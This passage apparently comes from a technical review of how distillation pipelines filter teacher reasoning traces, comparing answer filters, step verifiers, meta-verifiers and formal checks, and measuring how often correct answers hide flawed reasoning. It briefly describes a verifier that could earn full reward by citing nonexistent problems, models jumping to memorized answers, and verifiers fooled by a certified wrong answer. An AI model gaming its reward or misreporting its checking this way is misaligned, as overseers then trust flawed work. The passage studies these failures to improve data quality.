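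*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali et al., 2026) applied the idea to biology, where expert labels are especially scarce. A typical question asks whether suppressing one gene in a liver cell line changes the activity of another. A random guess is right about half the time, so nearly every step would count as good under the rule that one success in eight is enough. Chan and colleagues instead required a success rate of about half, and combined the Monte Carlo labels with the verdicts of judges prompted in three different ways. A label counted as more reliable if the methods agreed on both that step and the 20 most similar steps in other traces.

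However, all three judges had the correct final answer. A judge that has the answer may be more likely to accept a step that leads to it, and the Monte Carlo labels have the same bias by construction. Agreement between the judges and these labels is therefore weaker evidence than if the judges had worked without the answer.

### Applying explicit rules

Rules can check steps without a learned judge, which may overlook a step or be fooled by it. Yuan and colleagues' Python check on calculations is a simple example. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a broader kind in which each basic operation declares its inputs and outputs, and a program tests every step against those declarations. No one has to label the steps. But a step can have the right form and still be a bad inference.

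A formal proof language can test the inference itself. *LeanPRM* translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and bases the step's label on whether Lean accepts the translation. In one example, an attempted proof needs a number larger than an arbitrary $N$ and uses 1, and Lean correctly rejects the step. In another, a step uses the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$. The Lean version cites the library theorem in a form that the installed version of the library doesn't accept, so the sound step gets a bad label. Translation can also hide errors. If the Lean version of trace B recorded only its equation, Lean would accept it, just as the Python check does.

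Outside mathematics, the rules for checking steps have to come from knowledge of the field. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, August 2026) built such checks for faults in air-handling equipment, respiratory diagnoses and insider-trading cases. Its models write each step in a fixed form that lists the evidence cited, the rule or relation invoked and the conclusion. A large language model then compares the step with a collection of domain rules. It marks the step verified if the applicable rules support it, violated if one contradicts it, and unresolved if the rules or evidence don't settle the matter. A teacher's trace enters the training set only if every step is verified and the conclusion matches the reference.

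The third verdict, given to about 1% to 2% of steps, keeps gaps in the rulebook from counting as approval. To test the other verdicts, Zhang, Wang and Liu compared the checks with reference chains of reasoning that had not been used to build the rules. Domain professionals had prepared or validated some of these chains, and others came from the benchmarks' annotations. Agreement was 99.2% in the industrial cases, 98.9% in the legal ones and 97.7% in the clinical ones.

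Agreement fell to between 85.8% and 91.0% on the hardest subset, test cases with wrong conclusions. An answer filter would already have removed such traces, so the drop may not apply to the traces a pipeline keeps, but it shows that the high averages depend on the mix of cases. The checker also knew the correct conclusion when judging.

The written rules seem to matter. When Zhang, Wang and Liu had the large model rely on its own judgment instead, the share of the students' traces with only valid steps fell from 83.2% to 60.7%. However, someone has to write the rules and keep them current, and the checks can certify only what the rules cover.

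### When the steps are themselves verdicts

When the student is learning to be a verifier, its training traces consist of judgments about whether each step in someone else's solution is correct. Each judgment can be compared directly with a human label, much as an answer filter compares a final answer with the reference.

Khalifa and colleagues used this approach to build a verifier called ThinkPRM. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, received problems and solutions from PRM800K and critiqued each step, ending each critique with a verdict of correct or incorrect. They kept a trace only if it had a readable verdict for every step, every verdict matched the human label, and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 traces, split roughly evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. These traces used about 8,000 of the human step labels.

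That was enough to train a good verifier. A 14-billion-parameter student located errors on ProcessBench better than the same base model trained without written critiques on all of PRM800K's roughly 712,000 labels. Although the student had trained only on mathematics, it was also better at picking out correct solutions, by 8 percentage points in physics and 4.5 in programming. Students trained on 65,000 filtered traces did better than those trained on 1,000.

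To test whether the step labels helped, Khalifa and colleagues also filtered on the final verdict alone. This looser filter kept a trace if its last verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", matched whether the solution's answer was right. It kept 128,000 traces, compared with 65,000 for the filter on every step. But when used to guide another model's search for solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on the larger set was a substantially worse verifier than one trained on the smaller set.

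The rules of the two filters may explain why. When a solution is wrong, the looser filter accepts a trace that marks the wrong step as the error. It can do worse on a solution like trace B. The teacher was instructed to stop at the first incorrect step, so a trace that catches the bad cancellation ends with "incorrect". Because the solution's final answer is right, the filter discards that trace and keeps one that misses the error.

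Checking that a verifier's verdicts match the labels does not check its reasons. A verifier might reject trace B's cancellation on the grounds that 16/64 does not equal 1/4. The verdict is right but the reason is false, so the critique has the same flaw as trace B, a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. This is more likely when the verdicts are easy to guess. In the 1,000 traces, 92.3% of the step labels were "correct", and on a solution without errors, a teacher that approved every step without reading it would match every label. Incorrect solutions are a better test because the teacher has to reject the faulty step, but it can still do so for a bad reason. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "spurious chains may still exist".

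### Checking the criticism

One reply is to check the critique as well as the verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for mathematical proofs that lists the problems it finds and then gives a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it only for following the required format and for coming close to an expert's score $s$:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr).$$

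For a flawed proof, this formula gives full reward to a verifier that reports a nonexistent problem but assigns the right score. To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' grades of a sample of the verifier's analyses. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade became a third factor in the reward, so a correct score with a nonexistent problem no longer earned full reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

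A filter that used only scores would have missed this improvement. But the quality figures come from the meta-verifier, whose ratings also rewarded the verifier during training, so part of the gain may reflect the meta-verifier's biases. Independent experts grading both sets of analyses would measure the improvement more convincingly.

Shao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, but the meta-verification procedure they used to label new proofs automatically could also serve as a filter. The verifier analyzes each proof several times. When an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and the majority decides whether it is valid. A proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses with that score are judged valid. If no analysis finds a problem that is confirmed, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases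 are sent to experts or discarded. This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

The argument for adding a meta-verifier is that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. If the verifier reports that trace B cancels digits illegitimately, the meta-verifier only has to check that line. But it reviews only reported errors, so if every analysis misses the cancellation, trace B gets full marks.

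## How often does a correct answer come with flawed reasoning?

Most pipelines apply the answer filter first, so the flawed traces it lets through determine how much work is left for a step filter. Let $p$ now be the share of a teacher's traces that are sound, meaning that they contain no false or invalid step. Let $a$ be the probability that a sound trace matches the reference answer, and $g$ the probability that a flawed one does. Sound traces that pass make up $pa$ of the total and flawed traces that pass make up $(1-p)g$, so the flawed share of the kept traces is

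$$c=\frac{(1-p)\,g}{(1-p)\,g+p\,a}.$$

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 traces for multiple-choice questions with four options. If 600 traces are sound and all of them reach the right answer, then $p$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 1. If the 400 flawed traces pick an option at random, 100 of them are right, so 14% of the kept traces are flawed. If the questions instead ask for a number that flawed traces get right only 2% of the time, eight flawed traces pass and the share falls to 1.3%. If the questions are multiple-choice again but so hard that only 200 traces are sound, 200 of the 800 flawed traces pass, and half of the kept traces are flawed.

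Writing the formula in terms of odds separates the two influences:

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{g}{a}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The last factor is the odds that a trace is flawed before filtering, and the filter multiplies these odds by $g/a$. With four options, it cuts the odds to a quarter, which isn't enough when most traces start out flawed. The filter is weakest on hard problems and on questions with easily guessed answers. Rejecting correct answers because of their formatting doesn't change $g/a$ if it affects sound and flawed traces equally.

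Heavy sampling brings in more flawed traces from the hardest problems. Suppose a teacher never solves a problem soundly but reaches the right answer by bad reasoning 2% of the time. With one attempt, the problem almost certainly drops out of the dataset. With 100 attempts, the number Yuan and colleagues drew, at least one flawed trace passes the answer check with probability $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%.

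The flawed share of the training set then depends on how many traces the builders keep per problem. Suppose half of the problems are like this one and the teacher always solves the other half soundly. If the builders keep every trace that passes, each easy problem contributes 100 sound traces and each hard one contributes two flawed traces on average, so 2% of the training set is flawed. If they keep at most one trace per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate, 46% of it is flawed.

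There is some evidence of this effect in real samples. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, introduced Minerva, a Google model trained on technical text, and drew 256 solutions per problem from its 62-billion-parameter version. On MATH problems where the majority vote was wrong and only one sample had the right answer, they estimated that about 30% of the right answers came with flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found something similar on AIME problems. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning was much higher when any right answer among many samples counted than when a reward model chose one sample to grade.

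### Why flawed reasoning so often gives the right answer

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. Flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer far more often than that. Yeadon and colleagues collected physics traces that give a direct estimate of $g$. They had three frontier models of 2026 each solve 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, excluding multiple-choice questions to limit guessing. Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained a false step, and 24 of those still had the correct answer. This puts $g$ at about 22%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

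A flawed trace can still reach the correct answer, partly because a trace with a false step usually has many true ones, and the false step may not affect the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted flawed traces with correct answers into six types. The traces came from Qwen3-4B, a small open model they had trained with reinforcement learning to get correct final answers on mathematics problems. One of their examples is the cancellation in trace B.

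| Type of flaw | Example | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0, but the solution is 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Checks that $n^2+n$ is even for $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes several confused steps, then the correct $x=1003$ with no justification | 21 |
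| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds $x=-5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. One extra sentence would repair the trace that divides by $x$, but not trace B. However, dividing by $x$ in the same way to solve $x^2=2x$ would lose the solution 0.

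Coincidences can be much harder to spot than trace B's. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point, shifts it and reflects it again, and the solver has to undo six rounds. The model counted each of the three operations as a full round, so it undid only two rounds. Two rounds return every point to its starting position, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six. Contest formats also create coincidences, because many problems ask for $m+n$, where $m/n$ is the real answer in lowest terms. As Mang and colleagues point out, a solver who gets a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22 still reports 29.

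Models also generalize from small cases. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a model asked to find a formula for a sequence defined in terms of itself. It listed the terms 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 and guessed that they were multiples of the golden ratio, rounded down. It then checked the guess against the sequence instead of proving it. Guesses like this probably succeed often on contest problems, because problem writers tend to choose neat answers.

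A model may also remember the answer instead of deriving it. In another example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the forces, recalled that the shape is a parabola, wrote "I've seen this" and added a two-line justification.

To see how often a model can produce an answer without reasoning, Mang and colleagues had their model give only final answers and collected its 64 most likely ones for each problem. Across four benchmarks, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. On the AIME, 64 different random guesses would cover only 6.4% of the possible answers. The model's candidates included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This fits the idea that the model jumps to a memorized answer when its derivation fails. But Mang and colleagues acknowledge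 that the evidence is only a correlation. A model might also use clues in the question to narrow down the candidates.

### What researchers have measured

To measure how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning, researchers usually have people read the solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected Minerva's solutions to 100 MATH questions, 20 from each of the five difficulty levels. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students with competition experience review solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 contest problems. Of these solutions, 117 had the correct answer. Each review went through three rounds, with a different reviewer in each.

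For *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues recruited seven evaluators who were olympiad medalists or had relevant doctoral training. The evaluators graded five models' solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 2009 and 2023. The figures in the table cover only the problems with a definite final answer.

Mang and colleagues also published human labels for 859 correct answers from two versions of their small model. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, the 2023 AMC (an easier American competition), and random samples of two larger collections. Nobody chose these problems for their tendency to produce flawed reasoning, so the labels give a better estimate of its usual rate than labels from a set built to provoke failures.

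Ren and colleagues had a panel of language models judge 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote for competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The panel looked for solutions that replaced the derivation the question was meant to test with a shortcut, such as guessing an answer and checking only that it fits.

| Study | Problems | What counts as a flaw | Flawed share of correct answers |
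|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | MATH | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | 8% |
| Mang and colleagues | MATH-500 | Any of the six types above | 14% |
| Mang and colleagues | AIME 2024 | Same | 41% |
| Mang and colleagues | AMC 2023 | Same | 45% |
| Mang and colleagues | OlympiadBench | Same | 53% |
| Guo and colleagues | Olympiad-style contests | Any error, logical gap or unjustified conclusion | 50% |
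| Mahdavi and colleagues | IMO shortlist | Anything short of a complete solution without significant errors | 86% to 100%, by model |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Hard physics questions | A false claim, but not a missing proof | 16% |
| Ren and colleagues | Competitions and Humanity's Last Exam | A shortcut in place of the intended derivation | 8% to 44%, by model |

The 16% figure for the physics traces depends heavily on one person's judgment. Physicists and a pair of language models labeled the traces separately, and they disagreed on whether a trace contained an error in about a fifth of the cases that both covered. The lead author settled these disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and this decided 16 of the 24 traces counted as having a correct answer but flawed reasoning. Those 24 are only a tenth of all the traces, so a stricter or more lenient referee could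 have changed the 16% considerably.

The panel that looked for shortcuts missed 39% of those that experts had identified, and it flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. When Ren and colleagues used expert labels to correct the rates estimated by an earlier version of the judge, the rates rose in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

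### Why the rates differ so much

Question difficulty explains much of the spread, as the formula predicts. Minerva's rate was below 5% on the easiest MATH questions and 30% on the hardest, though these figures are rough because each level had only twenty questions. Guo and colleagues found flawed reasoning in all 13 of the IMO solutions they reviewed that had correct answers.

On problems from OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA training dataset, 22 of 52 solutions with correct answers (42%) had flawed reasoning. (The paper's text gives 57.7%, but its table shows that this is the share with sound reasoning.) The 42% rate is probably the most relevant to distillation, because the problems come from a real training set and strong reasoning models wrote the solutions.

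The form of the answer may matter too. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 42% of all solutions to the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a set of physics problems that is also very hard. They suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than the formulas PHYBench often requires, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

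The rate can be even higher on questions selected because a model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues built a challenge set of 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They then had stronger models answer each question once, and people reviewed the results. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers (13.8%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (29.6%), 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 (42.3%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%).

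The percentages are not base rates, because the researchers chose questions that had already produced this failure. These questions tend to have a wrong route to the right answer, and stronger models may also take it. One geometry problem states that four points lie on a line without giving their order, and all the models overlooked the other possible orders. o4-mini's rate may also be too high because its solutions were so brief that reviewers had trouble telling whether the missing steps were sound.

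The definitions differ mainly in how they treat missing steps. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for every function satisfying $f(x^2-y^2)=xf(x)-yf(y)$. A model tries $f(x)=kx$, finds that it works and gives it as the answer. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't shown that no other function works. The solution fails under the criteria of Mahdavi and colleagues and those of Guo and colleagues, but Yeadon and colleagues would not count the omitted proof alone as an error. Counting such omissions as errors helps explain why the rates are so high for olympiad problems, where ruling out other answers is often most of the work.

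The rate also depends on how serious an error must be to count. Wang and colleagues let their reviewers ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, which would exclude many of the irrelevant errors in the six-part classification. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for defects in solutions to the 2026 AIME. Solutions with a correct answer had an average of 0.99 defects each, but only 0.17 that the panel classified as fatal, so at most 17% of these solutions can have contained a fatal defect.

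A shortcut can be free of errors. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so finding primes with the right product proves that they are the answer. A step filter should keep this trace, and it isn't obvious that learning the method would make a student worse.

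Shortcuts and incorrect steps overlap only partly. Ren and colleagues used a model to check 226 solutions with correct answers for incorrect steps. It found no error in 15% of the solutions with shortcuts and reported an error in 53% of those without. The right definition of flawed reasoning for a training set depends on what the student should learn. A student that has to write proofs needs examples that prove the answer is unique, but one that only has to give correct answers may not.

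Newer models seem to do better, but comparing studies can't show by how much. The physics traces came from models about a year newer than those in the olympiad studies, but the subject was different and the definition more lenient. Ren and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving successive versions of the same models the same questions, with one judge for each model family. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell from 50.3% in Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% in Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in Opus 4.8. Size alone doesn't explain such differences, since Wang and colleagues found a smaller share of flawed solutions in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics than in a general-purpose one with 70 billion parameters, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

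A better teacher doesn't necessarily make the filter more effective. The results from Ren and colleagues let us compare the share of shortcuts among all of a model's solutions with the share among its correct ones, which an answer filter would keep. For GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models, filtering would reduce the share from 60.4% to 44.1%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share is 20.9% before filtering and 21.2% after. For six of the models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, filtering would change it by less than 1.5 points. The judge's mistakes may hide part of a real difference. But GPT-4.1's shortcuts gave the right answer only 7% of the time, while those of Claude Opus 4.7 were right slightly more often than its other solutions. If we treat shortcuts as the flaw in the formula, $g$ is about as large as $a$ for Claude Opus 4.7, so the answer filter leaves the proportion of shortcuts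 almost unchanged.

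## Which flaws does a verifier still miss when the answer is right?

When a step filter follows an answer filter, every trace it receives already matches the reference answer, so detecting wrong answers no longer helps. But a verifier tested on a mixture of right and wrong answers can score well largely by detecting the wrong ones. The relevant measure here is the verifier's recall on flawed traces with right answers, which is the share of those traces that it flags.

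### Showing the verifier the answer

Yeadon and colleagues measured this recall on the 237 physics traces that gave the 16% rate above. They had labeled the final answer and the first false step separately, which split the traces into 130 with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but a false step. Eight models acted as verifiers, from Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak open model, to Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic. Each verifier read the numbered steps and reported whether they contained an error and, if so, where it first occurred.

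The researchers showed the verifiers only the problem and the trace in some runs and added the reference answer in others. They presented the answer either as an unverified candidate that the verifiers should not trust or as certified correct. The certified version came with a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of sound traces passed, so a coin toss scores 0.5. The eight verifiers averaged 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. These gains don't necessarily show better checking of the reasoning. An answer filter, which ignores the reasoning and flags every trace whose answer differs from the reference, would have scored 0.888 while passing all 24 flawed traces with right answers.

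The certified answer raised recall on wrong-answer traces by 29.9 percentage points. On flawed traces with right answers, recall fell from about 52% to 44%, a change of −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). The interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the answer lowers recall on these traces, but it gives no evidence that the answer helps.

Among traces with right answers, the only ones a step filter would receive, the verifiers' balanced accuracy was 0.586 without access to the answer and 0.597 with it. Giving the verifiers the answer made them pass more sound traces but also more flawed ones.

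The same thing happened when verifiers saw the certified answer only after giving a verdict. On average, they then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had initially passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed right-answer traces they had initially passed.

In a separate test, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found no consistent benefit from giving models the correct answer. For *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, they had four models look for bad steps in 600 items from PRMBench, a benchmark for step verifiers, with and without that answer. The items covered redundant steps, invalid steps, and a mixed group that included missing conditions. There was no significant change in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and error type, and the effect in the other was negligible.

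Even when the verifiers in the physics study correctly flagged a trace, they often marked the wrong step. They identified the exact first false step in 26.1% of the flawed traces without the answer and in 37.9% with the certified answer. Giving them the answer also led them to place more of their flags after the first error, perhaps because they were working backward from the conclusion. This matters for a pipeline that tries to repair the faulty step, but not for a filter that discards the whole trace.

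### Swapping the certified answer

Wrong-answer traces might contain more obvious errors, so comparing them with right-answer traces can't show that the answer itself drives the verdicts. Yeadon and colleagues therefore tested seven of the verifiers by keeping each trace fixed and changing only the answer labeled as correct in the prompt.

For 82 traces with wrong answers, the researchers told verifiers that the trace's wrong answer was correct. The share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when verifiers were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a verifier had identified the exact false step without seeing an answer. It passed the trace in 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when told that the trace's wrong answer was correct.

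For 50 sound traces with right answers, the researchers certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of traces the verifier flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the verifier marked a reasoning step as wrong, even though the labels showed no error there.

A wrong certified answer also misled stronger verifiers. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces when it was given no answer, but only 19.2% when the certified answer matched the trace's wrong one.

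A right answer is evidence that the reasoning is sound, so there is some reason to rely on a certified answer. In a filtering pipeline, though, the answer filter has already used that evidence, so a step filter that is also given the answer may largely repeat the answer filter. It may also fail on the same problems. If the reference is wrong, the verifier is given a certified answer that matches each kept trace's wrong conclusion. The verifiers missed the most errors in this situation.

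Some pipelines do show the judge the answer, including the biology and fault-diagnosis pipelines described earlier. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a strong model the reference answer, had it compare pairs of traces, and then trained other models on the comparisons. They drew eight verdicts per pair and kept the 85% of pairs for which at least five agreed. Voting removes unstable verdicts, but it can't remove a bias toward the reference answer if all eight verdicts share it.

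Even when the reference answer is withheld, the trace's own conclusion may still influence the verifier. Yeadon and colleagues also tried hiding that conclusion by showing the trace one step at a time. Balanced accuracy over all the traces fell to 0.614, compared with 0.637 for whole traces without the reference answer. This may be partly because one false alarm at any step was enough to flag the trace.

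### Which errors get through

Yeadon and colleagues also sorted the 24 flawed traces that reached the right answer by the role the false step played in the solution. The last two columns give the average share that the verifiers flagged.

| Role of the false step | Example | Traces | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory or later repaired | Claims that a matrix has rank 1, then calculates its rank as $d$ | 8 | 45.3% | 35.9% |
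| Side remark | Misdescribes a wave's phase when the question asks for its amplitude | 7 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| Slip that doesn't change the result | Uses a wrong factor of 1 or −1 twice, so that it cancels | 7 | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| Failure of the main argument | Concludes that a violin's resonance frequency falls because its amplitude falls | 2 | 87.5% | 56.2% |

The violin answer was right because a mute adds mass, which also lowers the frequency. This example is the closest to trace B's cancellation. The verifiers usually caught the two failures of this kind when they did not have the answer, but two traces are too few to establish a rate. In the other 22 traces, the argument for the answer held up despite the false step, so a student trained on them would mostly see valid reasoning with a false statement in it.

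All the results for flawed traces with right answers are uncertain, because they are based on 24 traces and the lead author settled the labels of 16 of them. The human and model annotators also knew the reference answers, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in traces whose answers matched. The swap test on wrong-answer traces is more reliable because it covers 82 traces and depends mainly on whether their final answers were wrong, which the annotators rarely disputed.

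These labels don't count a missing proof as an error, and verifiers also overlook missing steps. The pipeline in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) first checks the final answer, then has a verifier judge whether the reasoning justifies it. The researchers inspected 17 solutions on which this verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4 and found that the verifier was wrong about 13. In 10 of those, it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Most of these 10 used a technique that could plausibly have led to a full proof. A verifier may overlook such a gap if it can fill in the missing step itself.

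Checks on calculations miss errors in the choice of what to calculate. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a program that tests the equations in solutions to math problems. Of the solutions with wrong answers, 67.1% contained no false equation. The program flagged solutions with a wrong plan less often than it flagged correct solutions.

### What two filters leave behind

The formula for a step filter given earlier also works for two filters in a row, if the incoming traces are the ones that the answer filter kept. Let $c$ be the flawed share of those traces, $s$ the verifier's recall on them, and $f$ the share of sound traces that it wrongly flags. After both filters, the flawed share is

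$$c'=\frac{c\,(1-s)}{c\,(1-s)+(1-c)(1-f)}.$$

In the physics study, 24 of the 154 traces with right answers were flawed, so $c$ is 0.156. At that rate, 1,000 traces with right answers would include 156 flawed traces and 844 sound ones. If $s$ is 0.5 and $f$ is 0.2, the verifier passes 78 of the flawed traces and 675 of the sound ones, so about 10% of the kept traces are still flawed. It also discards 169 sound traces to remove 78 flawed ones.

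The averages that Yeadon and colleagues measured give a slightly worse result. Without the reference answer, $s$ was about 0.52 and $f$ was 0.345, which leaves 11.9% of the kept traces flawed and discards 37% of all traces. With the certified answer, $s$ fell to about 0.44 and $f$ to 0.243, which leaves 12.1% of the kept traces flawed and discards 27% of all traces. The certified answer makes the filter discard fewer traces but hardly changes the proportion of kept traces that are flawed.

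In terms of odds,

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

The filter lowers the flawed share only if $s$ is greater than $f$, so high recall alone is not enough. Without the answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97.2% of all traces with errors, but it also flagged 92.2% of the sound ones. The study's totals imply that Fable 5 flagged only about 30% to 50% of the flawed traces with right answers, but it wrongly flagged just 4% of the sound ones. By the formula, between 9% and 12% of the traces it kept would be flawed.

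When a larger share of the incoming traces is flawed, more flawed traces remain after filtering. Guo and colleagues, who used a stricter definition of a flaw, found flawed reasoning in 42% of the correct answers on problems from a real training set. If a verifier caught half of those flawed traces ($s = 0.5$) and wrongly rejected 20% of the sound ones ($f = 0.2$), 31% of the kept traces would still be flawed.

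*PRO-Step* measures the effect of a step verifier on training data for models that answer questions by searching for information. It builds pairs of preferred and rejected steps. When it chooses the preferred steps by final answers alone, 19.8% come from traces with a right answer and a flawed intermediate step. Adding the verifier reduces this to 10.7%. However, QwQ-32B labeled the flaws and also supplied the labels used to train the verifier, so an error that both models overlook wouldn't appear in either percentage.

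### Errors that teacher and verifier share

A verifier's recall depends partly on which model wrote the trace. A model makes a false step when its training has made that step likely. A verifier trained on similar text, or built from the same base model, may have learned the same mistake and therefore miss it.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that the teacher and the verifier would each get a share $q$ of problems wrong, and that the correlation between their errors is $r$. On a problem that the teacher gets wrong, the verifier would also have gone wrong with probability

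$$q+r(1-q).$$

Suppose the teacher and the verifier each have an error rate $q$ of 30%. If their errors are independent, the verifier would also make 30% of the teacher's errors. With the correlations that Liu measured, this share rises to 63% for models from different families (correlation 0.47) and 78% within one model (0.68). If the verifier misses exactly the errors it would have made, its recall is 70% with independent errors, 37% with a verifier from another family and 22% when the teacher checks its own work. Real verifiers won't follow this rule exactly, and Liu's correlations concern final answers, not individual steps.

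Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so a strong verifier from another developer isn't necessarily independent of a strong teacher.

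A lenient verifier will accept many errors no matter which model made them, so the test for a shared blind spot is whether a verifier accepts its own errors more often than other models' errors, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) explains in a study of medical image questions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison across nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own.

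Checking a model's work with the same model achieves little, perhaps also because a reasoning model has often corrected the errors it can recognize before it finishes a trace. It has already missed the remaining errors once, so a second check is unlikely to find many of them. This would apply to most current teachers. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

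These studies looked at wrong answers. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether model family affects how well a verifier catches errors. They compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance on its own flawed traces with its performance on other models' traces, and did the same for Fable 5 and its relative Claude Opus 4.7. Neither comparison showed a significant difference, and the direction reversed depending on whether the verifier had the answer. The test could detect only differences of about 20 points or more, and most of its traces also had wrong answers.

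A second verifier from another family should help, but less than it would if the two verifiers' misses were independent. If each verifier misses half of the flawed traces, both miss 25% of them when their misses are independent and 37% when their misses have a correlation of 0.47.

### Following an error and still recognizing it

Models can sometimes recognize an error that they would follow when continuing a solution. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this with a small student model and a larger teacher. It takes 85 wrong student solutions to problems the teacher can usually solve, cuts each one off at several points, and has the teacher continue from there.

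The teacher solved these problems 82% of the time from scratch, but only 29% of the time when continuing from the latest cut. The student's own wrong answer appeared in 35% of those continuations, compared with 1% of the attempts from scratch. When the teacher continued from partial solutions that the student had gone on to finish correctly, its success rate stayed above 90%, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

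The researchers then asked the teacher to list the errors in the same partial solutions, without showing it the reference answer. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it listed were real. This share was about the same whether the teacher could complete the partial solution correctly rarely or nearly always. A verifier from the teacher's family may therefore catch some errors that it would have carried forward when continuing the solution.

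But these percentages measure precision, not recall. A verifier that reports one glaring error in a trace and misses three others has perfect precision. Another model, given the reference answer, judged which reported errors were real. The swap test suggests that such a judge may flag steps too readily when the trace's conclusion is wrong. The experiment also used only solutions with wrong answers, so it provides little evidence about $s$.

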